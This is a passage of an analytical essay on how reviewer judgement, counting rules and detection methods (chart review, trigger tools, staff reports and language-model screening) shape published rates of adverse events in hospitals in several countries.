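The Australian team traced 195 of the 1,993 disputes to a physician who had missed a document, considered a different injury or misapplied the study's rules. A third reader can correct these mistakes. The other 90% seem to have been real differences of opinion, where it is less clear that the third physician's answer was better than the first two. Two-thirds of the disputes ended in favour of an adverse event. This may be because careful discussion brings out injuries that one reader overlooked, or because a physician who points to a possible injury is more persuasive than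 one who saw nothing.

A Dutch study by Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009), *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*, tested whether discussion between two physicians makes their result more reliable. Over 4,272 records, kappa between the two physicians in each pair was 0.64 before they discussed their differences, as good as the New York result. A second pair of physicians then reviewed 119 records, and kappa between the two pairs' judgments was 0.25.

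A likely explanation is that physicians who review records together come to share a standard, which differs from pair to pair. High agreement between colleagues would then partly reflect common habits. The second comparison was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.45, but even the top of that range is far below 0.64. Zegers and colleagues concluded that two physicians using a consensus procedure were no more reliable than one.

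This result is also a reason to doubt that the Australian consensus corrected the first two readers' errors. The third physician heard both colleagues' views before deciding, and so did not judge the record independently. In New York, the supervising physicians read disputed records independently, but all six came from Boston and also directed the review in their regions.

### Strict and lenient physicians

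Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how readily physicians blame care. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* examined the work of 127 physicians who had read the New York records independently. In 971 of the 7,533 pairs of reviews (12.9%), the two physicians were in extreme disagreement about whether an adverse event had occurred. Both found one in fewer pairs, 757 (10%).

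The analysis also compared how often each physician found at least slight evidence of an adverse event. The rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%, even after an adjustment that compared each physician's results with those of the whole sample. Pairs tended to agree more as physicians gained experience of reviewing. Practice may have made their judgments more accurate, but they could equally have been learning what their colleagues expected.

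The New York physicians mostly read different records, so some of the spread in their judgments could have come from differences between the patients. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012) ruled this out by having 30 American and Canadian physicians rate the same 319 cases. Each case was a short report on a patient who had got worse or developed a new problem after leaving one of 11 hospitals in Ontario. The physicians received standard training and used the six-point scale, on which a rating of 4 or more counted as an adverse event.

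The strictest physician found adverse events in 7% of the cases and the most lenient in 68%. All 30 agreed that seven cases were due to disease, but no case was called an adverse event by more than 28 of them. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26, and some pairs agreed less often than chance would predict. Forster and colleagues tested whether the physicians' country, years since graduation, experience of reviewing, involvement in lawsuits or attitude to medical error predicted their scores, and none did.

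Physicians with full hospital charts might agree more often than these physicians did. These physicians read summaries, some of which relied on what patients had said by telephone, and problems that arise at home weeks after treatment may be harder to attribute than events on a ward. Even so, the range from 7% to 68% is so wide that a study with only a few reviewers could report a high or low rate just because of which reviewers it hired.

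Forster and colleagues also estimated how many reviewers a case needs. Because no laboratory test can establish whether care caused an injury, they used latent class analysis, a statistical method that infers each case's true status from the pattern of agreement among reviewers. In their model, about 46% of the cases were true adverse events, and the average physician caught 64% of these and correctly cleared 83% of the other cases.

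With these figures, if one physician calls a case an adverse event, there is about a 77% chance that it is one. The chance rises to about 92% if two out of two physicians say so, and to about 98% if three out of three do. Forster and colleagues therefore recommend requiring agreement from at least three reviewers to be 95% certain about a particular case.

Single readers can also distort the overall rate. Suppose the same average physician reads 1,000 records that contain 100 true adverse events. The physician finds 64 of the 100 but also mistakes 17% of the 900 event-free cases, or 153, for adverse events. The total is 217, more than twice the true number. When true events are rare, false alarms easily outnumber misses. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007) also found, in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, that a single reviewer tends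 to overestimate the rate and that several reviewers are more accurate. Screening records first can reduce this overcounting, because true events are more common among the records physicians then read.

In this model, whatever best explains the physicians' pattern of agreement counts as the truth, which can produce odd results. If 14 of the 30 physicians call a case an adverse event, the model gives a probability above 99% that it was one, even though most of them said it was not. That follows if each physician independently misses a third of true events. But the model cannot detect whether physicians as a group are too reluctant or too ready to blame care. Adding physicians reduces the effect of one person's strictness but does not correct a bias they all share.

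### Five hundred records read three times

Eric Thomas, the first author of the original Utah and Colorado count, and his colleagues directly tested how far a published rate depends on these choices. They obtained three independent reviews of each of 500 records from the 1992 sample. *The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates* (2002) reports kappas of 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events, well below New York's 0.61, and 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent adverse events, close to New York's 0.24. New York's low figure for negligence was therefore probably not an accident of using only two teams, although Brennan and colleagues had hoped it was.

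Thomas and his colleagues then varied how confident the reviewers had to be and how many had to agree. The rates of both adverse events and negligence changed substantially. Requiring three highly confident reviewers instead of one reduced the count, according to California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report*. The rate in the Australian records also changes, from about 20% when only one reader must find an event to about 10% when both must.

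When two physicians disagree about whether an adverse event occurred, one of them must be wrong, but the study had no independent way to establish which. Two physicians who agree may also both be wrong. The evidence therefore does not support the summary in a trade newsletter's article, *Wrong-patient errors are underreported* (2002), that physicians were wrong about a third of the time.

The result mattered because a national estimate was based on this kind of review. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical error caused 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year in the United States. California Healthline reported the new study's conclusion that the true number could be 50% lower or 30% higher, depending on the rules for confidence and agreement. Applying those margins to the two ends of the Institute's range would widen it to between 22,000 and about 127,000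 deaths a year.

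## Why similar methods gave rates from 3% to 17%

The best evidence on why the rates differ comes from the two teams whose results were furthest apart. Both reviewed records from 1992, in samples of nearly equal size, but the Australian team found adverse events in 16.6% of admissions and the Utah-Colorado team in 2.9%. Members of both teams then compared their procedures and recalculated the Australian rate under American rules. They published the results in 2000 as a pair of papers on iatrogenic injury (injury caused by medical care).

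### Five differences in the rules

*A comparison of iatrogenic injury studies in Australia and the USA I* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000) identified five differences that affected the rates. The causation cut-offs below come from *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008), a review of eight record-review studies.

| Choice | Australia | Utah and Colorado |
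|---|---|---|
| Earlier admissions linked to the sampled one | Nurses passed on any link, however old | Nurses applied a time limit that varied with the patient's age |
| Lowest causation score that counted | 2 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 |
| Physicians reading each flagged record | Two, and a third if they disagreed | One |
| Events counted | All those associated with the sampled admission | Only those that belong in a yearly incidence |
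| Kinds of event | Included some that the Americans left out | Narrower |

All five differences made the Australian rate higher. Both teams scored causation on the same six-point scale, but the Australian team accepted a score of 2, which means slight to modest evidence that care caused the injury. Its count could therefore include events that the reviewers thought were more probably caused by disease. In Utah and Colorado, an event counted only if the physician thought care was the more likely cause.

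Some of the other differences probably had modest effects. About 9% of the Australian adverse events had happened before 1991, so excluding events more than a year or two old would have removed roughly a tenth of them. Hamilton and colleagues say that later studies lowered their estimates by about 3% by using one physician instead of two. The Australian data on disagreement between reviewers also suggest a small effect: on average, a single first reader found an adverse event in about 15% of admissions, compared with 16.6% after the consensus procedure.

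Applying all the American rules cut the number of Australian events from 2,353 to 1,499. This gave an Australian rate of 10.6%, which Thomas and his co-authors compared with an American rate of 3.2%. The American rate is slightly above the published 2.9% and matches the crude count of 475 events in about 14,700 records.

The Australian rate went from nearly six times the American rate to just over three times. The gap shrank from 13.7 percentage points to 7.4, so the rules accounted for a little under half of it.

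The joint team could remove Australian events that the Americans would not have counted, but it could not add American events that only the Australian rules would have included. When a nurse in Utah screened out a record because the earlier admission was too old, no physician read it, so any event in it went unrecorded.

### Counting injuries, admissions or patients

The fourth difference, over which events to count, probably had the largest effect on the rates. Suppose a patient's new hip becomes infected, and the infection is discovered when the patient returns to hospital a month later and takes two more stays to clear. This one injury affected four admissions, including the one for the original operation. Researchers measuring the incidence of injury count it once, while those measuring its prevalence among admissions count every affected stay in their sample.

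The Harvard team wanted incidence and counted each injury at the stay where somebody first discovered it. Its physicians identified 1,278 adverse events in the New York records, but Brennan and colleagues based the published rate on 1,133 of them:

| When the injury happened | When staff discovered it | Events | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the sampled stay | During the sampled stay | 647 | Yes |
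| During the sampled stay | In later outpatient care | 78 | No |
| During the sampled stay | In a later hospital stay | 67 | No |
| In earlier outpatient care | During the sampled stay | 167 | Yes |
| In an earlier hospital stay | During the sampled stay | 319 | Yes |

Counting injuries when they are discovered leaves out some that happened during the sampled stay and includes some that happened before it. The earlier injuries stand in for those that would come to light only after the patient had gone home. If hospitals injure patients at a steady rate, about as many injuries from earlier stays should be discovered during the sampled stays as injuries from the sampled stays are discovered during later ones. The New York reviewers found 319 of the first kind and only 67 of the second, probably because many later stays were in other hospitals or were otherwise missing from the record under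 review. Counting by discovery avoids most of this loss.

The Australian team counted an admission if an adverse event had happened during it or was still a reason for it, even if doctors had known about the injury for months. The team estimated that this rule raised its figure by 20% to 25% over a count of injuries, and that its 16.6% of admissions corresponded to about 13 adverse events per 100 admissions. If that estimate is right, the rule explains more than half of the fall from 16.6% to 10.6%. That share is approximate, because some events would have failed more than one of the American rules.

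Both ways of counting are valid, but they suit different purposes. A health department that wants to know how much injuries add to hospitals' workload needs to count every affected admission. The Australian team used its figure to estimate that adverse events took up 3.3 million bed-days a year. An insurer wants to know how many injuries could lead to a claim, so it needs to count an infected hip once, even if the patient is readmitted three times. Reviewers of AI agents' logs would face the same choice if a mistake made in one session came to light in another.

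Davis and colleagues calculated both prevalence and incidence for New Zealand. They found adverse events associated with 850 of the 6,579 admissions, a prevalence of 12.9%. Staff had recorded 735 of these events during the sampled admission, an incidence of 11.2%. Both figures include injuries that happened outside public hospitals. Nearly a fifth of the 850 happened elsewhere, most often in a doctor's rooms, at the patient's home or in a rest home, and leaving those out lowers the prevalence to about 10.4%. The team's preliminary estimate of how often public hospitals caused preventable injuries was 6.3%.

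The rate also depends on whether a study counts patients or adverse events, because one patient can suffer several. Vincent and colleagues describe a 53-year-old man who entered a London hospital with infected leg ulcers. Staff did not treat the ulcers aggressively enough, the infection spread to the bone, and surgeons had to amputate both legs below the knee. Staff also mismanaged his urinary catheter, which caused a separate injury. He accounted for two of the study's 119 adverse events, which occurred in 110 patients. Those patients made up 10.8% of the sample, but dividing the number of events by the total number of patients in the sample gives 11.7%.

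In other studies, the difference between the number of events and the number of patients was sometimes larger. De Vries and colleagues list a Canadian study with 289 events in 255 patients and another British study with 136 events in 110 patients. But counting events instead of patients cannot explain the gap between the Australian and American rates, because both teams recorded no more than one event per patient.

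### What the matched rules left unexplained

After the joint team matched the two studies' rules, the Australian study still had three times as many adverse events. To explain the difference, *A Comparison of Iatrogenic Injury Studies in Australia and the USA II* (Runciman, Webb and colleagues, 2000) sorted all the events from both studies into 98 categories and compared how often each occurred.

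The American and Australian results showed no statistically significant difference in 38 categories, which held 67% of the American events but only 28% of the Australian ones. In another 33 categories, which held 31% of the American events and 69% of the Australian ones, the Australians found seven times as many events as the Americans.

Events in those 33 categories amounted to about 7.3% of admissions in Australia and 1.0% in Utah and Colorado. These categories, about a third of the total, therefore account for 6.3 of the 7.4 percentage points that still separated the two overall rates.

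The 38 categories without a significant difference are weaker evidence that the two countries were alike. Many of them were small, and a real difference in a small category can fail to reach statistical significance. Together, the 38 categories contained roughly 420 Australian events and 320 American ones, about 3.0% and 2.2% of records, and that difference in rates is too large to be explained by chance.

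Runciman and colleagues also compared the events by severity. In both studies, events that caused major disability occurred in 1.7% of admissions, and fatal events in 0.3%. Events that caused minor disability were about six times as common in Australia. This suggests that the two teams found similar rates of serious injury, about 2% of admissions, and differed mainly on less serious events.

The evidence for a shared core is uncertain because the match for major disability depends on how the joint team aligned two different grading scales. The Australian team had graded disability by how long it lasted, while the American team had separate grades for minor and major temporary disability. De Vries and colleagues count only 40 permanent disabilities among the 475 American events, or 0.3% of records, so most of the 1.7% with major disability must have been temporary. Before the conversion, the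 Australian team had found 315 permanent disabilities, or 2.2% of records. The rates might therefore differ if only permanent disability were compared.

Deaths can be compared directly between the Australian study and the Utah and Colorado study, but both counts are small. The Australian rate of 0.3% means about 43 deaths in the sample, and de Vries and colleagues list 31 for Utah and Colorado, or nearer 0.2%. These counts are compatible with equal death rates, but also with an Australian rate twice as high.

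Even the number of deaths depended heavily on the rules. The Australian team had originally attributed 112 deaths to adverse events, and the American rules removed more than half of them. One likely reason is the causation cut-off. When a very ill patient dies, a physician can often find slight evidence that care contributed, and under the Australian rules that was enough to count the death. The team had estimated 18,000 deaths a year from adverse events in Australian hospitals, whereas a rate of 0.3% would imply about 8,500.

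### Worse care, earlier discharge, fuller records or different reviewers

The severity figures make it unlikely that worse care in Australian hospitals, the simplest explanation, accounts for most of the remaining gap. If Australian surgeons and physicians had been three times as careless, we would expect more deaths and major disabilities as well as more minor injuries. The figures don't rule out a difference in quality, because poor nursing or poor infection control could cause many minor injuries and few deaths. The first of the two papers left the question open, and the second found no definitive difference in quality, either in the two sets of data or in the literature.

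Runciman and colleagues suggested instead that hospitals in the two countries differed in when they admitted patients and sent them home. This would affect the count because an injury is counted only if it prolongs the stay or leaves a disability. A hospital that keeps a patient with a urinary infection for two more days has a longer stay to record, while one that sends a similar patient home with tablets may have nothing to record. A patient with a painful wound might be admitted in one country but given an outpatient appointment in the other, where a sample of admissions would miss them.

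This explanation fits the severity pattern, because hospitals have little choice about admitting someone with a major injury. It would also mean that part of the gap comes from a real difference in the hospitals' practices, though not in how often they injured patients. The Australian rehabilitation patient's catheter infections did not count, but they could have counted if the patient had been due to go home that week.

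Reviewers find more injuries in complete records, so fuller Australian records might also explain part of the gap, but the Australian figures suggest that the effect is too small to explain all of it. Even when four parts of the record were missing, reviewers found adverse events in 11.5% of Australian admissions. If the American rules had cut that rate by the same proportion as the overall Australian rate, it would have been about 7%, more than twice the figure for Utah and Colorado. This comparison covers only missing documents. American records could be complete and still contain less evidence of injury if doctors were less inclined to record minor complications, perhaps for fear of being sued.

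The remaining explanation is a difference between the reviewers. In an earlier comparison between Australia and New York, the Australian nurses flagged far more records than the New York screeners. The Australian physicians then confirmed adverse events in 38% of the flagged records, compared with about 17% in New York, which suggests that the nurses weren't merely sending on more doubtful cases. Australia's lower cut-off for causation accounts for some of this gap, but its physicians may also have been more willing to count a setback as an injury from care.

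Runciman and colleagues also hypothesised that the American reviewers had under-reported certain kinds of problem more than the Australians had. They considered the biases "consistent with, and appropriate for, the quite different aims of each study". The Utah-Colorado researchers were interested in injuries that might expose doctors to lawsuits, and the Australians in the burden that injuries place on the health system. For example, a urinary infection that adds two days to a hospital stay rarely leads to a lawsuit, but thousands of these infections take up many hospital beds.

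A study's purpose can affect the count through its written rules. The Australians' decision to include every affected admission suited a study of hospital workload, and the American cut-off of 4 resembles the civil court standard of "more likely than not". The reanalysis removed the effect of such rules, so the remaining difference would have to come from unwritten standards, such as the examples instructors used in training or a reviewer's sense of which injuries were worth recording. The next question on the form may also have mattered. After finding an adverse event, American physicians had to judge whether a colleague had been negligent, while Australian physicians had to judge whether the event was preventable. Some American physicians may have been reluctant to raise the question of negligence over a trivial injury.

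The reanalysis could not test this directly, because it used judgements the two groups had already made on different records. A direct test would have both groups review the same records, half under instructions about liability and half under instructions about quality. Without such a test, the difference could also come from how strict the physicians in each group were.

### New Zealand, London and the effect of purpose

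Studies from other countries provide an indirect test. The table uses the counts that de Vries and colleagues compiled for six of the eight studies they reviewed. The rates are crude, so the two American rates are slightly higher than the published estimates.

| Study | Main purpose | Lowest causation score | Patients with an adverse event | Permanent disability or death, share of all patients | Disability none or under a month, share of events |
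|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah and Colorado | Liability | 4 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 53% |
| New York | Liability | 4 | 3.8% | 0.8% | 57% |
| Canada | Quality | 4 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 56% |
| London | Quality | 4 | 10.8% | 1.6% | 66% |
| New Zealand | Quality | 2 | 12.9% | 1.9% | 62% |
| Australia | Quality | 2 | 16.6% | 3.0% | 46% |

De Vries and colleagues point out that the two liability studies have the lowest rates. But both were American, and some of the same researchers ran them, so we cannot use the table alone to separate the effect of purpose from that of country or team.

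New Zealand has a no-fault compensation scheme, so doctors there have less reason to fear that an entry in the notes will be used against them. If fear of lawsuits keeps injuries out of records, or makes reviewers reluctant to find them, New Zealand should have a high rate, and it does. But Davis and colleagues also used the low Australian cut-off for causation. Their high rate could come from the cut-off, the compensation scheme or the study's purpose.

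In London, Vincent and colleagues used the stricter cut-off of 4 and usually a single physician, as in Utah and Colorado, and British patients can sue for negligence. They still found adverse events in 10.8% of patients, more than three times the rate in Utah and Colorado. So a high rate does not require either a low cut-off or a no-fault scheme. This favours the studies' differing purposes as an explanation, although a pilot in four specialties at two hospitals is weak evidence.

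Evidence from within the United States also suggests that quality research finds higher rates than liability research. A review that De Vries and colleagues class as quality research covered 3,141 admissions to the medical service of one hospital. Its rate was 7.5%, about twice that of the liability studies. This comparison is also imperfect, because one hospital's medical patients may differ from those of a whole state.

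The Canadian study suggests that a study's purpose may affect the rate less than the gap between Australia and the United States implies. It covered 3,745 records from 20 hospitals, used the cut-off of 4 and focused on quality, and its rate was about twice the American ones. But it left out children and obstetric patients, and in New York the rates were low for newborns (0.6%) and obstetric patients (1.5%). Including these groups would probably have lowered the Canadian rate to less than twice New York's.

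The last two columns of the table are harder to reconcile with Runciman and colleagues' account. Minor injuries made up 53% and 57% of the totals in the liability studies and between 46% and 66% in the quality studies. The share should have been smaller in the liability studies if their reviewers had mainly passed over minor injuries. Permanent disability and death were also at least twice as common in the quality studies. Differences in rules and patients could explain this, as they evidently did for many of the Australian deaths, but nobody has matched the rules for the other pairs of studies. The finding of a shared core of serious injuries therefore applies only to Australia and Utah-Colorado.

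### Comparisons that survive

The New York and Utah-Colorado rates are the easiest to compare because the teams had the same purpose and the same cut-off for causation. They found adverse events in 3.7% of admissions in New York and 2.9% in Utah and Colorado, and Thomas and colleagues regarded the results as similar. The share of adverse events due to negligence was also similar, at 28% in New York, 33% in Utah and 27% in Colorado. But adverse events in New York were about twice as likely to involve a death (13.6% compared with 6.6%).

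Australia's and New Zealand's prevalence rates, 16.6% and 12.9%, are also reasonably comparable. Both teams used a cut-off of 2, and the New Zealand forms closely followed the Australian and American ones. If the Australians had relied on single readers, as the New Zealanders mostly did, their rate would have been about 15%, roughly two percentage points above New Zealand's. Comparing Australia's 16.6% with New Zealand's incidence of 11.2% would instead give a gap of 5.4 points.

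The fairest figures for comparing Australia and the United States are 10.6% and 3.2%. The original figures, 16.6% and 2.9%, are not comparable. Even the fairest figures do not show that Australian patients were three times as likely to be injured, because the teams may have applied different unwritten standards and the hospitals admitted and discharged patients differently.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the same reviewers applied the same rules to every group. In New York, patients aged 65 or over had adverse events in 5.9% of admissions and those aged 16 to 44 in 2.6%. In Australia, the rates were 23.3% for those aged 65 or over and about 12% for those aged 15 to 44. The Australian rates are four to five times as high, yet both studies found that older patients had about twice the risk of younger ones. If reviewers are strict or lenient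 with everyone, both groups' rates change but the ratio between them stays much the same.

The rate of about 10% that Hamilton and colleagues report from several countries is harder to interpret. De Vries and colleagues found a similar median, 9.2%, across the eight studies they reviewed, but this agreement is weaker evidence that the figure is right because the teams borrowed their methods from one another. *Estimating the incidence of adverse events in Portuguese hospitals*, for example, describes a protocol based on Harvard's, with changes introduced in Britain, New Zealand, Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden and Brazil. Teams that share forms, definitions and a purpose are likely to get similar rates, and all their counts would leave out any injuries that this kind of review tends to miss.

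## What chart review misses, and the methods that followed

Rereading records cannot reveal injuries that nobody wrote down. To find those, researchers need a second source of information about the same patients.

### Following patients during their stay

A team in southwestern France counted adverse events among the same 778 patients, on 37 wards in seven hospitals, in three ways. Investigators gathered data on a single day for the first count, throughout each patient's stay for the second, and from the records afterwards for the third. They compared each count with a list of cases that ward staff had confirmed.

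Record review found 66% of the medical and surgical patients on the list, and following patients through their stay found 70%. The gap was much wider for patients with preventable events, at 40% and 64%. This is probably because preventability depends on what the staff knew and why they acted as they did. Staff can explain this while the patient is still on the ward, but they often leave it out of the notes.

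The true share of injuries that record review finds may be lower than 66%, because an injury that nobody on the ward recognised would also be missing from the list. The one-day survey did worst, producing many false alarms and finding none of the most serious events. None of the three methods suited obstetric patients.

Following patients through their stay therefore seems the better way to study preventable harm. Investigators who did this agreed closely on which patients had suffered an adverse event (kappa 0.83). But the method requires investigators on the wards, and it doesn't work for admissions that are already over.

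### Whether the notes acknowledge the injury

Record review also depends on how openly staff describe an injury. In the New Zealand survey, physicians noted whether anything in the record indicated or suggested that care had caused the harm. Davis, Lay-Yee and colleagues (2003), in *Acknowledgement of “no fault” medical injury*, report the results for 883 patients who had an unintended injury and a resulting disability:

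| Did the record acknowledge that care caused the injury? | Patients | Judged to be adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 717 | 672 (94%) |
| No | 166 | 81 (47%, adjusted for the sample design) |

About 90% of the adverse events were therefore acknowledged in the notes. Davis and colleagues call this remarkably high and suggest that fear of lawsuits may keep doctors elsewhere from being so open. They had no comparable figure from a country where patients sue, so the effect of the no-fault scheme on openness remains a guess.

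The result may also mean that reviewers mostly endorsed what the treating staff wrote, in which case chart review largely counts the injuries that staff recognised at the time. The same physician read the note and judged the cause, so a colleague's remark that a drug had caused the bleeding may have settled the question. Reviewers did identify 81 events in which staff had not attributed the injury to care, but somebody had still described those injuries. The 90% figure does not cover injuries that left no trace in the record.

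### The trigger tool

The Harvard procedure takes too much physician time for most hospitals to use routinely. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American organisation that promotes patient safety, developed a cheaper method called the Global Trigger Tool. It grew out of the Harvard procedure and earlier work at a Utah hospital on detecting harm from drugs.

A trigger is a clue in the record that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal lab result, an order to stop a drug, or a dose of an antidote. If a patient received naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, the reviewer looks for signs that the patient had been given too much painkiller. Two or three trained staff, usually nurses and pharmacists, search for triggers in the drug charts, test results, operation records and notes. When they find one, they investigate whether an adverse event occurred and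 how severe it was. A physician checks their findings. Under the Harvard procedure, the nurse only flags the record and the physician has to find the injury.

The two methods also define harm differently. The trigger tool counts any unintended physical injury that care caused or contributed to, if it required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or led to death. The injury does not have to prolong the stay or cause a disability, so the Australian rehabilitation patient whose catheter infections needed repeated treatment but did not prolong the stay would count.

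### Three methods at the same hospitals

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared the tool with voluntary reporting by staff and with the Patient Safety Indicators, a program that searches the diagnosis codes hospitals assign at discharge. American hospitals commonly used both methods. The team applied all three to 795 randomly chosen adult admissions from October 2004, at three large hospitals with well-established safety programmes.

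At one of the hospitals, a physician-led team also reviewed everything available on the same patients, including their records from other visits and their billing data. Classen and colleagues used this fuller review as the reference for estimating sensitivity and specificity, and tested a broader set of diagnosis codes there as well:

| Method | Events found at three hospitals | Sensitivity at one hospital | Specificity at one hospital |
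|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Broader set of diagnosis codes | not tested at all three | 46.6% | 90.1% |

The three counts add up to 393, the total that Classen and colleagues give for all methods combined. Either no two methods found the same event, or the team credited each event to a single method. If there was no overlap, the trigger tool missed 39 events that the other methods found, including four of the eight deaths. The tool still found far more events than the other methods, but a hospital that relied on it alone could miss some of the worst cases.

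The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which had a stake in the results, partly funded the study, and every author had some affiliation with the institute. That is a reason to want independent figures for the tool's sensitivity, though it could hardly explain why staff reported only four events.

At least one adverse event occurred in 33.2% of admissions, about nine times New York's rate. The definition of harm explains part of this difference. Of the 393 events, 227 (58%) were in the mildest category, temporary harm that needed treatment, and most of these would probably not have met Harvard's definition. Leaving out all 227 gives 166 events, or about 21 per 100 admissions, still far above New York's 3.7%. Classen and colleagues add that hospital patients had become sicker since the 1980s. Their three hospitals were also referral centres, which treat unusually complicated cases.

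Later studies using trigger tools have also reported widely different rates of adverse events. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a review of published studies, found that the share of admissions with an adverse event ranged from 7% to 69% across studies, and the share of events that reviewers considered preventable from 7% to 93%. Trigger lists appear to leave reviewers as much room for judgement as the Harvard criteria did.

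Published studies also don't clearly show that the trigger tool screens records more accurately than the Harvard criteria. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) averaged the accuracy figures from published studies. Sensitivity was similar, at 86.6% for the Global Trigger Tool and about 84% for the Harvard method, but specificity was 68.2% for the trigger tool and only 11.5% for the Harvard method. However, the 11.5% comes from a single Spanish study, and the Australian nurses achieved a specificity of 67.3% with the Harvard criteria. Only ten of the 75 studies that used the Global Trigger Tool reported any accuracy figures.

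### Why hospitals' own reports find so few injuries

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US health department, which audits federal health programmes, has collected more recent evidence on voluntary reporting. Its reviewers identified 299 harm events in the care of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. In 2023 the office asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events, and 154 hospitals gave answers covering 266 of them.

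According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), hospitals had not captured 49% of the events and another 16% were unclear, which leaves about 35% definitely recorded. That is a far higher share than Classen and colleagues found, with reports for four of 393 events, partly because the auditors counted records in any surveillance system, such as one for tracking infections, as well as staff reports.

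HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that staff often did not consider the event to be harm, or said that recording such events was not standard practice. The London researchers had found the same attitude to recognised complications. Concealment therefore does not seem to be the main reason for the gap. A hospital that defines harm narrowly can record few injuries even when its staff report conscientiously.

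Even fewer events reach outside authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, and that hospitals reported five. A count based on those external reports would have included five events, while record reviewers found 266. Public reports of AI agent incidents depend on similar steps, since someone must notice the harm, consider it reportable and choose to report it.

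### Massachusetts in 2018

The best-known recent survey, *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) by David Bates and colleagues, covers a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Trained nurses searched the records for triggers and other signs of harm, and physicians decided which cases were adverse events. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions, more than six times the 3.7% rate in the Harvard study of New York hospitals.

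| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Admissions with an adverse event | 23.6% |
| Admissions with a preventable adverse event | 6.8% |
| Admissions with a preventable adverse event that was serious or worse | 1.0% |
| All adverse events | 978 |
| Events that were serious or worse | 316 |
| Deaths | 7, of which 1 was preventable |

Reactions to drugs accounted for 39% of the events, surgery and other procedures for 30%, patient-care events such as falls and pressure sores for 15%, and infections acquired in care for 12%.

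The New York and Massachusetts surveys differed too much for the rise from 3.7% to 23.6% to show that care got worse. As NEJM Journal Watch reports, the Massachusetts survey counted an injury if it required additional monitoring or treatment, much as the trigger tool does. A patient who developed a rash from an antibiotic and recovered after a dose of antihistamine would count in Massachusetts in 2018 but not in New York in 1984. Two-thirds of the Massachusetts events fell below the level of "serious", which the survey defined as harm that led to substantial intervention or prolonged recovery. The Massachusetts nurses also searched electronic records, which store every drug order and test result, whereas the New York screeners worked from paper. The surveys also covered hospitals in different states.

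Other figures from the same surveys suggest different trends. Serious preventable events occurred in 1.0% of Massachusetts admissions, the same percentage as negligent events in New York, though preventability is a broader idea than negligence. Death rates should depend less on how a study defines harm, because a death counts under either definition. Adverse events contributed to deaths in about 0.5% of New York admissions and 0.25% of Massachusetts admissions. The Massachusetts figure is based on seven deaths, too few to establish that care had become twice as safe, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.5%. Reviewers in the two studies may also have differed in how readily they blamed care for a death.

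A better way to detect change is for one organisation to repeat its own survey, as the Inspector General's office did for Medicare patients. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* gives a rate of 27% for October 2008 and about a quarter for October 2018. With 770 patients in the second sample, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points either way, so the figures are compatible with a small improvement or none. They do not show the sixfold deterioration that a careless reading of the Massachusetts survey would suggest.

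### Software as the first reader

Even with triggers, someone has to read every sampled record, so researchers have long hoped that software could do the first reading. *Electronically screening discharge summaries for adverse medical events* (2003) describes a program that searched doctors' discharge summaries for words associated with adverse events. The researchers tried it on 424 randomly selected admissions to the medical wards of one academic hospital. Two physicians independently reviewed the full record of every patient whose summary contained a trigger word, and the team checked a random sample of the others.

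The program flagged 251 admissions, and the physicians confirmed adverse events in 131 of them. Its sensitivity was 69% and its specificity 48%. These figures imply that about 190 of the 424 patients had an adverse event and that the program missed about 59 of them. Roughly a third of the patients it cleared had therefore had an adverse event, whereas the Australian physician found one in fewer than 1% of cleared records. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but a program that misses this many adverse events cannot replace the nurses.

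A word search may flag "bleeding" in the phrase "no bleeding" and miss an injury described in unexpected words. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handle these cases better, and since 2025 researchers have tested how well they detect several kinds of harm.

*Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* tested four models on finding pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs) that patients developed in hospital, using a manual chart review as the reference. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to judge whether surgical wounds had become infected. Infection-prevention specialists at American hospitals make this judgment by applying written national definitions. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*,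 a review of published work, describes a trial on harm from cancer drugs.

| What the software looked for | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event, by trigger words | 69% | 48% | 52% |
| Pulmonary embolism, with Google's Gemma model | 87.5% | 98.4% | 17% |
| Pulmonary embolism, with Meta's Llama 3 model | 100% | 96.2% | 9% |
| Surgical wound infection, with gpt-4o-mini | 100% | 69.4% | not given |
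| Harm from cancer drugs | about 95% | about 94% | about 15% |

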